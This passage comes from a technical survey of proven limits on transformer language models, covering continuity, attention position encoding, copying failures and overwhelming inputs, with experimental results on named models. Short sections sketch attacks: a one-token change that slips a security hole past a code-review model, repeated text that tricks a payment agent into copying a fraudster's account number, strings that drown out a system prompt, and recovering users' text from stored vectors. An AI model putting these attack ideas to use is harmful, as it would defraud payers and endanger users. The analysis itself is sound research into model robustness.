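Suppose a model has learned the sequence 0000…, and a second sequence is the same except that every thousandth symbol is a one. Just before a one is due, the text so far ends in a zero and differs from a row of zeros in about 0.1% of its positions. If that is below the model's δ, its output is nearly the same as for the row of zeros, and it predicts 0. It makes this mistake every time a one is due, so it never learns the second sequence. In general, a model that has learned one sequence cannot learn any other that is close enough to it, unless the two differ in only finitely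 many places. Pasten and colleagues call this isolation.

So no model of this kind can learn all periodic sequences. For any δ, a sequence with a single one in every *k* symbols falls inside the zone around 0000… once *k* is larger than 1/δ. The model also cannot learn both 0000… and 1010010001…, in which each gap is one zero longer than the last, because the share of ones in that pattern approaches zero. For the same reason, it can learn at most one of these four sequences: all zeros, and those with ones only at the powers of two, the squares, or the primes. A model must either fail on some patterns or predict with a lead that shrinks as the text gets longer.

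This theorem also gives no usable estimate of how long a period must be before a model fails. For any finite set of periodic sequences, even one that includes every period up to a million, some transformer learns them all. In the periodic sequence with *k* = 1,000, the failing model is still right 999 times out of 1,000, so its average error would be very low.

Pasten and colleagues tested trained models for the limit by giving them a pattern of zeros with a one at every *p*th place and asking them to continue it for 505 steps. A single wrong symbol counted as failure. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, continued the pattern correctly when *p* was small but failed when *p* exceeded a certain value. Most of the other models did the same, although two small Gemma models were exceptions.

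Isolation would produce a limit of this kind, but a simpler explanation is that, at the sizes in this test, the model may have needed more examples or lost count of the zeros since the last 1. Llama 2 managed longer periods when the prompt repeated the pattern ten times than when it showed the pattern once. Under isolation, no number of repetitions will help if the period is long enough.

### One wrong token in a Python function

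In another experiment, Pasten and colleagues prepared 100 Python functions in two versions, one correct and one with a single wrong token that broke the syntax, such as "for" in place of an equals sign. Each prompt contained two solved examples followed by one of these functions. The model had to answer 1 if the code compiled without syntax errors and 0 if it did not. A model that could do the task would give different answers to the two versions.

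Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 changed its answer in none. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models detected the error more often. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason in text before answering, did much better but still failed on at least 20% of the pairs.

These are real failures on a realistic task, and the changed token made up less than 1% of each function. It is less clear whether continuity caused them. The experiment had no version with many errors, which would have shown whether the models could do the task at all. Since phi-4 gave the same output in every case, its output may not have depended on the functions, perhaps because of the form of the prompt. On functions of fewer than 100 tokens, instruction-tuned models still failed on more than 15% of the pairs, and base models, which are not trained to follow instructions,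 failed on more than 80%. The theory predicts that errors will become easier to miss as functions get longer, but the shorter functions were also simpler, so comparing the two sets does not isolate the effect of length.

### A short question after a long document

Continuity does not specify how quickly the influence of a small part of the prompt declines. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved a rate. Let *t* be a long text, and let *x* and *x′* be two short texts of the same length that end in the same token. Then the model's output scores *F* satisfy

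$$\lVert F(t\,x) - F(t\,x') \rVert \;\le\; C\,\frac{\mathrm{len}(x)}{\mathrm{len}(t)}$$

where *C* depends only on the model. For a 20-token question after a 100,000-token contract, the fraction is 1/5,000, and it halves if the contract doubles in length. The condition on the last token is easy to meet, because chat software usually adds the same marker to the end of every user message.

When the short text comes first, the proof gives a slightly weaker limit, in which len(*t*) is raised to a power just below one.

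Yu and colleagues add up the effect over a whole answer and show that putting a long enough text before either of two such questions makes the model give any particular answer nearly the same probability for both. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". The text has to be much longer than the answer. In one version of the theorem, its length must grow faster than the square of the answer's length, which suggests a text of more than a million tokens for a 1,000-token answer.

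In practice, models give different answers to different questions about long documents, which the bound allows because *C* can be very large. If attention scores can range from −5 to 5, a single layer contributes a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, to the proof's estimate. That turns 1/5,000 into 4.4, which is enough to change the model's top choice, and further layers increase the estimate. The theorem proves that the question's influence eventually fades, but the length required may be longer than any people use.

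### Different vectors, same answer

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all of this. It proves that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors. "Almost surely" means with probability one when the weights start at random values, as they do before training.

The proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set with no volume. We can rule out the first case by finding one setting that separates the prompts, such as a head that attends almost entirely to the first token where they differ. Random starting weights therefore avoid the zero set with probability one. A step of gradient descent, the usual training method,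 cannot map a region with volume into a set with none, so training preserves the result. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given maximum length, the result holds for all of them at once.

The two results are compatible because the theorem on distinct vectors proves only that the distance is greater than zero, while continuity proves that it is small. The model's answer changes only if the difference is large enough to give another token the highest score. If "approve" leads "reject" by three points and the difference between two prompts changes the scores by 0.01, the model outputs "approve" for both. The theorem fixes a maximum prompt length, which guarantees a smallest distance. The continuity result sets no maximum length, so the smallest distance can shrink towards zero as prompts get longer.

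Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for prompts with the same final vector. They took 100,000 passages of ordinary text and code and compared about 5 billion pairs in each of several models. No pair was closer than their threshold of one millionth. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the smallest distance was 0.62. In a second search, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none were within the threshold.

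However, neither search focused on the pairs that the other theorems predict will be close. The first compared random passages, which differ at almost every position, while the continuity theorem concerns prompts that differ in a small share of their tokens. The second used pairs that differ only in their last token, which the continuity theorem does not cover. In a further test, the researchers rounded the models' weights to 4 or 8 bits and still found no matches. This test does not resolve Barbero and colleagues' warning about precision, because it used ordinary prompts instead of long, nearly identical ones.

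On real hardware, some prompts must share a final vector. A model with LLaMA 7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and its vectors of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has final vectors of 65,536 bits. Each token can carry about 15 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 4,400 tokens than possible final vectors. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes exact arithmetic, and they name quantisation as a possible cause of collisions. But this counting argument does not identify the matching prompts, and nearly all of them would be gibberish.

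The theorem on distinct vectors matters for diagnosing failures because a model that gives the same answer to two prompts may still have the difference between them in its vectors. For example, Ait Hou and colleagues recovered the correct length of a list from models that had reported the wrong one. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without an error, from the internal vectors of GPT-2, a small older model. Their method needs the vectors at every position, not just the last. With such a method, anyone who obtains a model's stored vectors may be able to read the user's text.

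### Pairs that differ in one place

One test based on continuity gives a model a long document and a copy in which one changed token reverses the right answer. The tester can lengthen both by adding the same harmless material, keeping their endings identical. As a control, a third copy should contain many such changes. If the model misses those too, it probably missed the single change because it can't do the task, not because the share of changed tokens was small.

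A tester can check for collapse using long runs of one symbol that differ in length by one, with and without commas to break them up. To test the bound by Yu and colleagues, the tester can ask two equally long questions with the same ending, placing each after documents of increasing length. The control for this second test is to ask the same questions with no document or a very short one.

Continuity predicts which wrong answer the model will give, which the theorem about long sums does not. If the model is confident about the original and the altered copy is close enough, it gives the copy the same answer. This makes a targeted attack possible in principle. For example, if a company uses a model to review code, an attacker could take a long file that the model confidently approves and change one token to create a security hole, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to" in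 a check on the size of an input. The theorem predicts that the model will approve the altered file too, which is what the attacker wants.

The attacker can shrink the changed share by adding more code, but does not know the model's δ. At ordinary file lengths, success depends on choosing a change that the model's attention does not pick out, and the theorem does not show which changes those are.

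## How well can attention tell positions apart?

A one-token change in a long file affects the answer only if the model's attention picks it out. Most current language models use RoPE, which makes a token's attention score depend on its distance from the query as well as its content. An attention head has to score relevant tokens above irrelevant ones at any distance, and for some tasks it also has to distinguish a token from its neighbour. Two papers from 2026 argue that a single RoPE head cannot keep doing both as texts get longer.

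### A score made of waves

RoPE divides each query and each key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The comparison depends on the angle between the query's arrow and the key's arrow, and so only on the distance *m* between the two tokens. The score is a sum of waves:

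$$S(m) = \sum_{n=0}^{h-1} A_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \varphi_n), \qquad \omega_n = B^{-n/h}$$

Here *h* is the number of pairs, and $A_n$ and $\varphi_n$ depend on the content of the two tokens. The speed $\omega_n$ is in radians per token, and the designer sets all the speeds by choosing the base *B*.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) uses a head with 64 pairs and a base of 500,000, as in Meta's Llama 3, as an example. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes about 5,215 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. The table also shows two pairs in between.

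| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 32,768 tokens | Largest change in one step, as a share of $A_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 5,215 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 167 | 196 | 0.038 |
| 32 | 4,443 | 7.4 | 0.0014 |
| 63 | 2.6 million | 0.01 | 0.0000025 |

The fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, but over long distances their contribution rises and falls so often that it behaves like noise. The slow pairs contribute nearly the same amount at every distance, so they keep a preference stable but barely separate one position from the next.

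Suppose a head's query comes from the word "country", and the head scores the keys of "France" and "chair" against it. The lead of "France" over "chair" is the difference between two scores, so it is also a sum of waves. Suppose the slow pairs give "France" a steady lead of 1 point and the fastest pair adds 2 cos *m* at distance *m*. The lead is then 3 points at distance 0 but −0.98 at distance 3, where "chair" scores higher. Over a long text, "chair" scores higher at a third of all distances. If the fastest pair adds only 0.5 cos *m*, "France" always scores higher, but its lead never changes by more than 0.48 from one distance to the next.

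### Why the odds approach even

In a long enough text, even the slow pairs turn many times, so their sum has no steady part. In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) proved that a head then becomes no more likely to favour a nearby token than one much further away. It also stops ranking tokens consistently, so a key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different one. The probability of each failure approaches 0.5 as the text gets longer.

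The lead of "France" is a sum of many fast waves. Over all the distances in a very long text, such a sum is distributed roughly like a bell curve centred on zero, so the lead is negative at about half of those distances, whatever it was at distance 0. Du and colleagues also proved that a score can stay the same when a key moves to another position, or even when a different token replaces the key.

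A larger base slows down every pair except the fastest. With 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, the value in the original design, every pair makes more than half a turn over 32,768 tokens. With a base of 500,000, 15 pairs make less than a quarter turn over that distance, so they can keep a preference steady. But the number of pairs that turn by at least 0.01 radians per token falls from 33 to 23, so fewer can separate neighbours. Du and colleagues prove that changing the base improves one ability only by weakening the other, and that the large bases now common in long-context models sacrifice the ability to tell positions apart.

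*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for each context length, from the distance at which a head stops favouring similar tokens over random ones. Below this minimum, a model can still have low perplexity (it predicts the next token well on average) while failing to retrieve information from far back, so a tester who measured only perplexity would miss the failure.

Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, requires the slowest pair to make less than one full turn over the whole context of *L* tokens, which gives

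$$B > \frac{L}{2\pi}$$

or about 159,000 for a million tokens. Liu also derives an upper limit, because with a very large base the slowest pairs turn so little per token that rounding removes the difference. However, a slowest pair that completes a turn does not make two positions identical. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, point out that the rotations in ordinary RoPE never all return to the same angles, so the formula marks where position becomes harder to read, not where it disappears. Liu further argues that deeper models need larger bases because misalignment builds up from layer to layer. That is less certain, since each layer rotates only its own queries and keys and does not pass the rotation on.

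### A limit on a single comparison

The bell-curve argument of Du and colleagues assumes that no single pair dominates the score. Wu and colleagues drop that assumption and work with whatever queries and keys a trained model produces. They define two failures for a window of *M* distances:

- **Semantic reversal** occurs at every distance where the lead of one key over another changes sign. Its probability is the share of distances in the window where this happens.
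- **Positional insensitivity** occurs when moving by one token changes the score by less than a chosen threshold ζ, measured relative to the overall size of the waves, $U = \sqrt{\sum_n A_n^2}$.

Both depend on how much of the score comes from fast pairs. Let *r* be the size of the fast waves alone divided by *U*. The largest one-step change in the window is then at most

$$\frac{\Gamma\sqrt{h}}{M} + R\,r$$

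where Γ and *R* depend on the set of speeds and on how precise the proof has to be. The first term covers the slow pairs. A pair counts as slow only if it turns by less than Γ/*M* per token, so this term vanishes as the window grows. To keep a one-step change of ζ, the head then needs an *r* of at least about ζ/*R*. But a larger *r* leaves less of the score in the slow pairs that keep the lead steady, so the lowest possible rate of reversal rises. Beyond some length, the same comparison must either reverse too often or respond too little to a one-token shift.

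The theorem holds the content of the tokens fixed and assumes that the scores follow a bell curve closely enough. It also gives a formula for a length by which the limit must apply. For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 64 pairs and a base of one million, this length is about 520 million tokens, even when the averages in the proof are allowed to be off by 10%. Unless the required sensitivity is extreme, the bound does not guarantee failure at shorter lengths. Trained heads may fail much earlier, but a tester has to measure when they do.

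### A diagnosis for 49 task settings

Wu and colleagues built RoPE Profiler to measure how well attention tells positions apart. The tool records queries and keys while a model runs an ordinary benchmark, then recalculates their attention scores as if the tokens had been at every other distance in the window. It reports one metric for how rarely preferences reverse and another for how strongly attention responds to a one-token shift.

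They applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings from nine benchmarks, using the 5% of heads whose share of fast waves varied most between tasks. Within this set, reasoning tasks tended towards reversal, and tasks that involve finding one of many keys tended towards insensitivity. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.66. A task near the top of a ranking is more prone to reversal than most others in the set, but its errors may have another cause.

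The researchers then changed the fast waves in the selected heads without retraining. They weakened the waves or stopped their rotation for the half of the tasks that leaned towards reversal, and strengthened them for the rest. The best variant improved accuracy in 31 of 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 of 49 for Llama, by up to 25.

The largest gains come from very small samples. Qwen's 20-point gain is a rise from 1 to 6 correct answers out of 25 on a task that involves counting the objects a person holds, and Llama's 25-point gain is a rise from 0 to 3 out of 12. With 25 questions, one lucky answer adds 4 points. Wu and colleagues also chose the best of at least three variants on the same examples they used to report the gain, and they note that nobody has checked the choices on new examples. The object-counting result is somewhat more convincing than most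 because all three variants in the first round helped, with 4, 5 and 6 correct answers.

One failure of the diagnosis fits the theory well. In three settings, the model had to find the item just before or after a target in a list. The tool ranked these three settings as the most prone to reversal in Qwen, so the researchers weakened the fast waves. No variant of this change raised accuracy at any of the three list lengths, and on the shortest lists most variants lowered it from 50% to between 25% and 33%. This is expected if fast waves separate neighbours, though each setting had only 12 examples.

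Strengthening the waves could also sharply reduce accuracy. When the researchers doubled the fast waves in 52 of Llama's 1,024 heads, its accuracy on one retrieval task fell from 83% to 5%. So these heads matter for retrieval, but the drop does not show that insensitivity caused the original errors.

### What other heads and layers can add

A limit on one attention head may not limit the whole model. The theorem requires a single comparison to find the right passage and distinguish neighbouring positions within it, but a model can use slow waves in one head for the first task and fast waves in another for the second. The model also applies a softmax and later layers after computing the scores, so a reversed preference in one head may not change the answer.

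Layers can also turn position into content. A head in the first layer can attend one token back, where fast waves work well, and copy the previous token into each vector. A later head can then search the whole text by content for "the token that comes after *Helen*", so it doesn't have to tell adjacent positions apart 50,000 tokens away. Wu and colleagues note that language models can learn position even without a positional encoding, because each token attends only to the tokens before it.

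Du and colleagues tested models with many heads and layers and concluded that having many heads and layers does not overcome the limitations. Their evidence for this is limited to the models they tested, because their proofs concern only the attention score.

Jerad and colleagues analyzed whole transformers, including the effects of rounding. They proved that ordinary RoPE lets a model look a fixed number of steps back, but only while the score for the right position exceeds the others by enough to survive rounding. In their experiments, small transformers with RoPE handled longer strings than those without any position encoding when checking whether a string ended in *a*, at six of the seven bases tried. RoPE did worse at every base when the task was to check whether the string started with *a* or contained *ab* anywhere, where it should not matter how far back the relevant symbols are.

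### The speeds that training favours

Every RoPE model has these waves, but training determines how much weight each one gets. Wu and colleagues examined the first layer of Qwen3-8B and found that a single pair accounted for 92% of the total squared wave size in their sample of comparisons between keys. The assumption that no pair dominates therefore fails for this layer. The dominant pair turns by only 0.54 radians over 32,768 tokens, less than a tenth of a full turn, so preferences that depend on it can stay steady over a text of that length.

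A head that avoids reversal by not using the fast pairs has fewer dimensions left for representing content. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) suspected that dimensions that rotate through a wide range of angles become useless for retrieval over long distances. In a controlled experiment, applying RoPE caused attention heads to make little use of some dimensions.

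*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) explains the choice of speeds by the training data. If the tokens that matter to each other typically lie within *W* tokens, the best speed is proportional to 1/*W*, because a faster wave repeats within that range and a slower one gives less detail. Natural language has links between adjacent words as well as between chapters, and Wu et al. found that the pattern of links is roughly similar at each scale. This helps to explain why engineers can often extend a model's context by slowing all its waves down after training. The method works when the links in the longer text are stretched versions of those in training, but it can fail when the relevant distance stays the same however long the text is. Tasks that depend on exact neighbours are therefore a natural first test of a model extended this way.

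Some failures on long inputs depend more on the length of the training texts than on any limit of RoPE. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports that queries and keys form separate clusters, which lets a head direct its attention to a placeholder token when there is nothing useful to fetch. Inputs longer than the training length disrupt this separation. Models with 1 and 3 billion weights performed better on longer inputs when only some of their dimensions rotated, all at high speed. The dimensions that do not rotate contribute the same amount at every distance, a case the theorem about a single comparison does not cover.

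### Copying text that repeats itself

The most concrete prediction about position concerns copying. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can copy a sequence. To write symbol number *k* of the copy, it can work out the corresponding position in the original. Or it can search the original for the last few symbols it wrote and copy whatever comes next.

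The second method fails when the text repeats itself. In the string *babaababb*, the sequence *aba* occurs twice, followed once by *a* and once by *b*. A model that matches only the last three symbols cannot tell the two occurrences apart. The first method is always correct, but it has to look back a distance that depends on the length of the string, and RoPE is best suited to looking back a fixed distance.

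In June 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus, all leading models at the time, though their makers have since released stronger ones. They set Gemini's reasoning to low and turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen. The models were asked to copy strings that were 128 to 4,095 symbols long and used only two distinct symbols. They were also asked to convert lists of 200 to 500 measurements, which repeated every 2 to 10 entries, into Python lists. Every model failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%, even though every input was far shorter than the models' maximum length.

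A copy counted as a failure if even one symbol was wrong, so the copies were less garbled than these scores suggest. If a model has a 0.07% chance of getting each symbol wrong, independently of the others, about half of its 1,000-symbol copies will contain a mistake. One mistake may still cause trouble for a program that needs an exact configuration file.

Another experiment varied repetition while keeping length fixed at 1,000 letters. Each string repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters, with some letters flipped at random. The fewer letters the researchers flipped, the more exact repetitions remained, and the worse GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen copied the string. A limit that depended on length alone, such as the one Meyer and colleagues derived by counting possible outputs, would not produce this pattern.

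#### Is the position encoding to blame?

Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer cannot copy every string of up to five symbols from a two-symbol alphabet if its attention depends only on relative distance. Two layers with RoPE can copy strings up to a length that grows roughly with the square of the size of the weights. Deployed models have dozens of layers, so limited expressivity does not explain their mistakes. More likely, training leads them to match sequences instead of positions.

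The researchers examined attention in a small two-layer model on a string it copied wrongly. The last layer attended partly to the correct position and partly to wrong positions nearby, spaced at regular intervals. The first layer showed signs of both methods, with some attention on the markers around the string and some at a fixed distance back. The researchers could not inspect the closed models this way, so the explanation remains a conjecture for those models.

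Stronger evidence comes from changing the encoding. In 2D-RoPE, each token has a row and a column, and every line break starts a new row. If the copy begins on a new line, each symbol's original is in the row above, either in the same column or a fixed number of columns away, regardless of the string's length. The researchers trained two language models with 1.4 billion weights that differed only in their encoding, then fine-tuned both on copying random strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. Each nested string in the table is two copies of a shorter string with a random symbol between them, and the shorter string is built the same way.

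| Strings | Encoding | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| Nested | RoPE | 21.6% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Nested | 2D-RoPE | 100% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

The position encoding clearly made the difference here, and the two models scored about the same on common-sense questions. But this does not confirm the theorems about fast and slow waves, because small models using three other schemes, including no position encoding, also failed to copy strings much longer than those in training. The difficulty comes from having to look back by a distance that changes with the input.

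### Prompts that separate place from content

The input family for copying is a list of *n* nearly identical records, and the model must reproduce the list or extract the value from one record. As a control, the tester can use equally long records with varied wording. A second version of the test can add a unique number to each record. If the numbers remove the errors, the model was probably matching sequences and losing track of its position in the list.

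To test for insensitivity, the tester can ask which item directly follows a named one in lists of increasing length. As a control, the tester can ask whether the named item is in the list. To test for reversal, the tester can add filler, a few tokens at a time, between a fixed question and a fixed relevant fact. Dilution would make accuracy fall smoothly with distance, whereas fast waves should make it jump up and down between nearby distances, at least if a few heads determine the answer.

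If a model copies by matching, its wrong answers should also be predictable, because it will copy whatever follows the same words elsewhere in the text. This could make a targeted attack possible. Suppose an agent copies bank details from a long file of suppliers into payment forms, and a dishonest supplier can edit its own entry. The supplier could take the text that comes just before another company's account number and repeat it before its own, so that the agent jumps to the wrong entry and copies the supplier's number. A distinctive company name right beside each account number would make this harder, because the agent would have something unique to match. Wen and colleagues tested repetitive strings and lists of measurements, not text written by an attacker, so the success rate of such an attack is unknown.

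## Can the point of failure be calculated for a particular model?

Most of the theorems so far contain a constant that depends on the model, and nobody has worked out its value for a real model. The continuity theorem, for example, guarantees that changing a small enough share of tokens cannot affect a model's answer, but it does not specify that share. Some researchers instead calculate a limit for a single trained network, using its actual weights.

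### Text that drowns out the rest of a prompt

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) considers prompts made of a long fixed string, followed by a short text that someone else can choose freely, and then a fixed final token such as a question mark. It defines the fixed string as overwhelming the model if the next token is the same for every free text up to a given length. For example, if a long contract overwhelms a model for free texts of up to 20 tokens, adding a clause of 20 tokens or fewer after the contract cannot change the model's next token.

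The continuity theorem implies that overwhelming strings exist but does not identify them. Testing cannot establish whether a given string is overwhelming, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ free texts of 20 tokens. Stambler and colleagues instead wrote an algorithm that uses the model's weights to try to prove that the string is overwhelming.

The proof compares two numbers. One is the worst-case deviation *W*, a limit on how far any token's score can differ between any two free texts. The other is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, which the algorithm measures by running the model once on any free text. The string is overwhelming if

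$$W < \frac{\text{gap}}{2}$$

If the top token scores 10 and the runner-up 4, half the gap is 3. With *W* below 3, the top token stays above 7 and every other token stays below 7. The limit on *W* is half the gap because the top score can fall while another rises.

#### How to bound the movement

The model in the paper has one layer and uses RoPE. Its feed-forward network runs in parallel with attention, so attention's output does not pass through it. The algorithm finds *W* in four steps.

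1. It works out how far layer normalisation can rescale and shift each coordinate of the vectors, over all possible free texts.
2. For every position, it finds the highest and lowest attention score that the final token could give it. At the free positions, it takes the extremes over the whole vocabulary.
3. It turns these scores into a limit on the share of attention that the free text can receive.
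4. It converts that share into a limit on the movement of attention's output, and then of the token scores.

The limit in step 3 is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_{\text{free}} e^{s^{\max}}}{\sum_{\text{fixed}} e^{s^{\min}} + \sum_{\text{free}} e^{s^{\max}}}$$

where $s^{\max}$ and $s^{\min}$ are the extreme scores at each position. Take 20 free tokens that can score at most 2, among fixed tokens that score at least 0. With 30 fixed tokens, the free text could receive up to 83% of the attention. With 480, it could receive at most 24%. So a longer fixed string makes a proof easier.

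Step 4 gives

$$W = U\,\bigl(W_{\text{att}} + (F+1)\,W_{\text{tok}}\bigr)$$

Here $W_{\text{att}}$ bounds how far attention's output can move, and $W_{\text{tok}}$ bounds how far normalisation can move the final token's own vector. *F* and *U* are the Lipschitz constants of the feed-forward network and of the final conversion into token scores. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a component can enlarge a change in its input.

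The running time grows roughly with the square of the fixed string's length plus the cube of the free text's length. The algorithm returns either "Overwhelmed" or "Inconclusive", and an inconclusive result may mean only that the bound was too loose.

Normalisation makes the bound looser than it would be for a standard design, because this model averages each coordinate over all positions, which lets the free text alter the fixed tokens' vectors. Deployed language models normalise each token's vector separately, so in a single layer the free text could not alter the fixed tokens' vectors. The published formula for arbitrary free text also seems to contain an error. The proof multiplies the effect of normalisation on the fixed tokens by those tokens' largest share of attention, but the formula uses the free text's largest share, which is much smaller when the fixed string dominates.

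#### When only the order is free

The tighter version of the algorithm restricts the free text to reorderings of one given text. Stambler and colleagues give the example of a program with the lines "a = 1" and "b = a + 1". A model that cannot detect the order of these lines cannot tell whether the program defines *a* before using it.

Reordering leaves every average over positions unchanged, so normalisation has the same effect for every order and $W_{\text{tok}}$ is zero. The error in the formula does not matter here either, because that term disappears. Only attention can change, because RoPE makes a token's score depend on its position.

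The algorithm then searches for the arrangements that give the free text the most and the least attention. It treats this as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The program may split a token, placing half of "be" in one position and half in another. Real text cannot do that, but allowing it can only widen the range of attention, so the limit remains valid.

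### A test on one layer

Stambler and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with vectors of 512 numbers on AG News, a collection of news articles. They tried three kinds of fixed string, up to 500 tokens long: random characters, sentences from AG News, and "what is it" repeated. The free text was any reordering of a line from *Hamlet* or of a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*. The 24 words of the *Hamlet* line have more than $10^{21}$ distinct orders.

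The algorithm proved that some of the fixed strings were overwhelming. The bound on *W* hardly changed until the prompt reached about 180 tokens, where it dropped sharply, and it dropped again at about 350. It fell steadily with length only for the repeated string.

The researchers also let the model keep writing and added each new token to the fixed string. The proof continued to hold for the *Hamlet* line after repeated or random strings, but it stopped working after a few tokens for the news sentences and the longer free text. The model may still have ignored the order after that, but the algorithm could no longer prove it.

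All of these results concern reorderings. The paper reports no experiment with arbitrary free text, which is what an attacker or an ordinary user would write. The results also show that the model's output is insensitive to the reordering, not that the output is wrong. After hundreds of repetitions of "what is it", a good prediction of the next token may not depend on the order of a line from *Hamlet*. A proof of overwhelming proves error only if two of the free texts have different right answers, as with PARITY or a search for bugs. The model gives the same output for both, so it gets at least one wrong, and comparing the output with the right answers shows which.

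Stambler and colleagues suggest that overwhelming strings could also make a model ignore part of its system prompt, the standing instructions from its operator. In their definition, however, the overwhelming string comes before the text the model ignores, whereas a system prompt normally comes before anything a user writes. Their other suggestion, in which the free text is a set of instructions and the fixed string is a problem, fits the definition of a free text better. A proof of overwhelming then shows that no instructions of that length will change the model's answer.

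### Why the bound fails in deeper models

In the first layer, each free token has one of a finite number of vectors, so the algorithm can check them all. After that layer, the vector at a free position also depends on the other tokens, so there are far too many possible vectors to check. Stambler and colleagues say that multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers, the obvious alternative, gives bounds that are too loose to be useful.

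*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and Cesista, 2025) shows how loose such bounds can become, even for models trained to keep them small. A transformer with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, the researchers had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. The model's true sensitivity is surely far lower, but the proof relies on the bound, and a bound that large cannot rule out that an imperceptible change in the input reverses the output.

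### How long a text a prompt can force

Meyer and colleagues' counting argument avoids this problem because it does not follow a change through the layers. They call a text accessible if some prompt makes the model produce exactly that text when the model always picks the most probable token. If a text is not accessible, no prompt can make sampling produce it with a probability above 50% either, because every token in it would need a probability above 50% and would be the most probable token.

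Their prompts are more general than ordinary text. A prompt consists of *m* vectors of *d* numbers each, and the numbers need not match any token in the vocabulary. Suppose that every number lies between −*r* and *r* and that the model cannot distinguish values within the same interval of width ε. The model can then distinguish at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

prompts. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens there are $V^n$ texts of *n* tokens, so some of them must be inaccessible once

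$$n > \frac{d\,\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}\; m$$

Beyond this length, each further token divides the largest possible share of accessible texts by *V*.

Pythia-160M, a small open model, has vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Meyer and colleagues estimated *r* at about 64 by running the model on random prompts, and set ε to 1/1,024, the spacing of half-precision numbers just above 1. The formula then gives about 836 tokens of output per prompt vector.

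For prompts made of ordinary tokens, a much simpler count gives a stronger limit. There are only $V^m$ prompts of *m* tokens, and each leads to one output, so they cannot produce every text of *m* + 1 tokens. This is true of any program that always gives the same output for the same input, not only transformers. The formula therefore matters mainly where someone can supply vectors directly, as an attacker who controls a model's internal vectors can. Meyer and colleagues point to earlier experiments on such attacks with similar results.

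#### How close the formula comes

To measure the real limit, the researchers used a method called cramming. They kept each model's weights fixed and adjusted one to five prompt vectors to try to make the model reproduce a target text. The targets were passages from books and strings of random tokens, with 20 for each combination of lengths.

Two predictions held up well. For a given number of prompt vectors, the success rate stayed high until the text reached a certain length, then fell sharply. In Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The models could reproduce longer strings when the text came from books than when it was random, probably because ordinary text is easier to predict.

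The predicted limit itself was less accurate. For Pythia-160M, the simple formula predicted a limit of 836 tokens per vector, 9.2 times the measured limit of about 90. Across seven models, its predictions were 8 to 20 times the measured limits, and for four of them they were more than ten times too large. Meyer and colleagues then adjusted the formula because the models' vectors fill only part of the available space and some next tokens occupy far more of it than others. The adjusted predictions were still 5 to 11 times the measured limits.

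The measurement method may explain part of the remaining gap. A failed search for prompt vectors does not prove that none exist, so the true limits may be higher than the measured ones.

#### The length at which copying collapses

The linear formula cannot explain a failure to copy, because a prompt that contains the text to be copied is at least as long as the text. For this case, Meyer and colleagues derived a limit that holds for prompts of any length:

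$$n > \left(1+\frac{4r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}\,\frac{\ln\!\left(e+e\,(2r/\varepsilon)^{q}\right)}{\ln V}$$

where *q* is a constant that specifies how to measure the distance between two prompts. The derivation assumes that a model cannot distinguish two prompts if the overall mix of vectors in one is close enough to the mix in the other. Unlike the assumption of limited precision for each number, this one is open to doubt. An attention head can pick out a single token from a very long prompt, although that token hardly changes the mix.

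For Pythia-160M, with *q* = 1, the formula gives a length with about 4,160 digits. No real copying failure comes anywhere near it.

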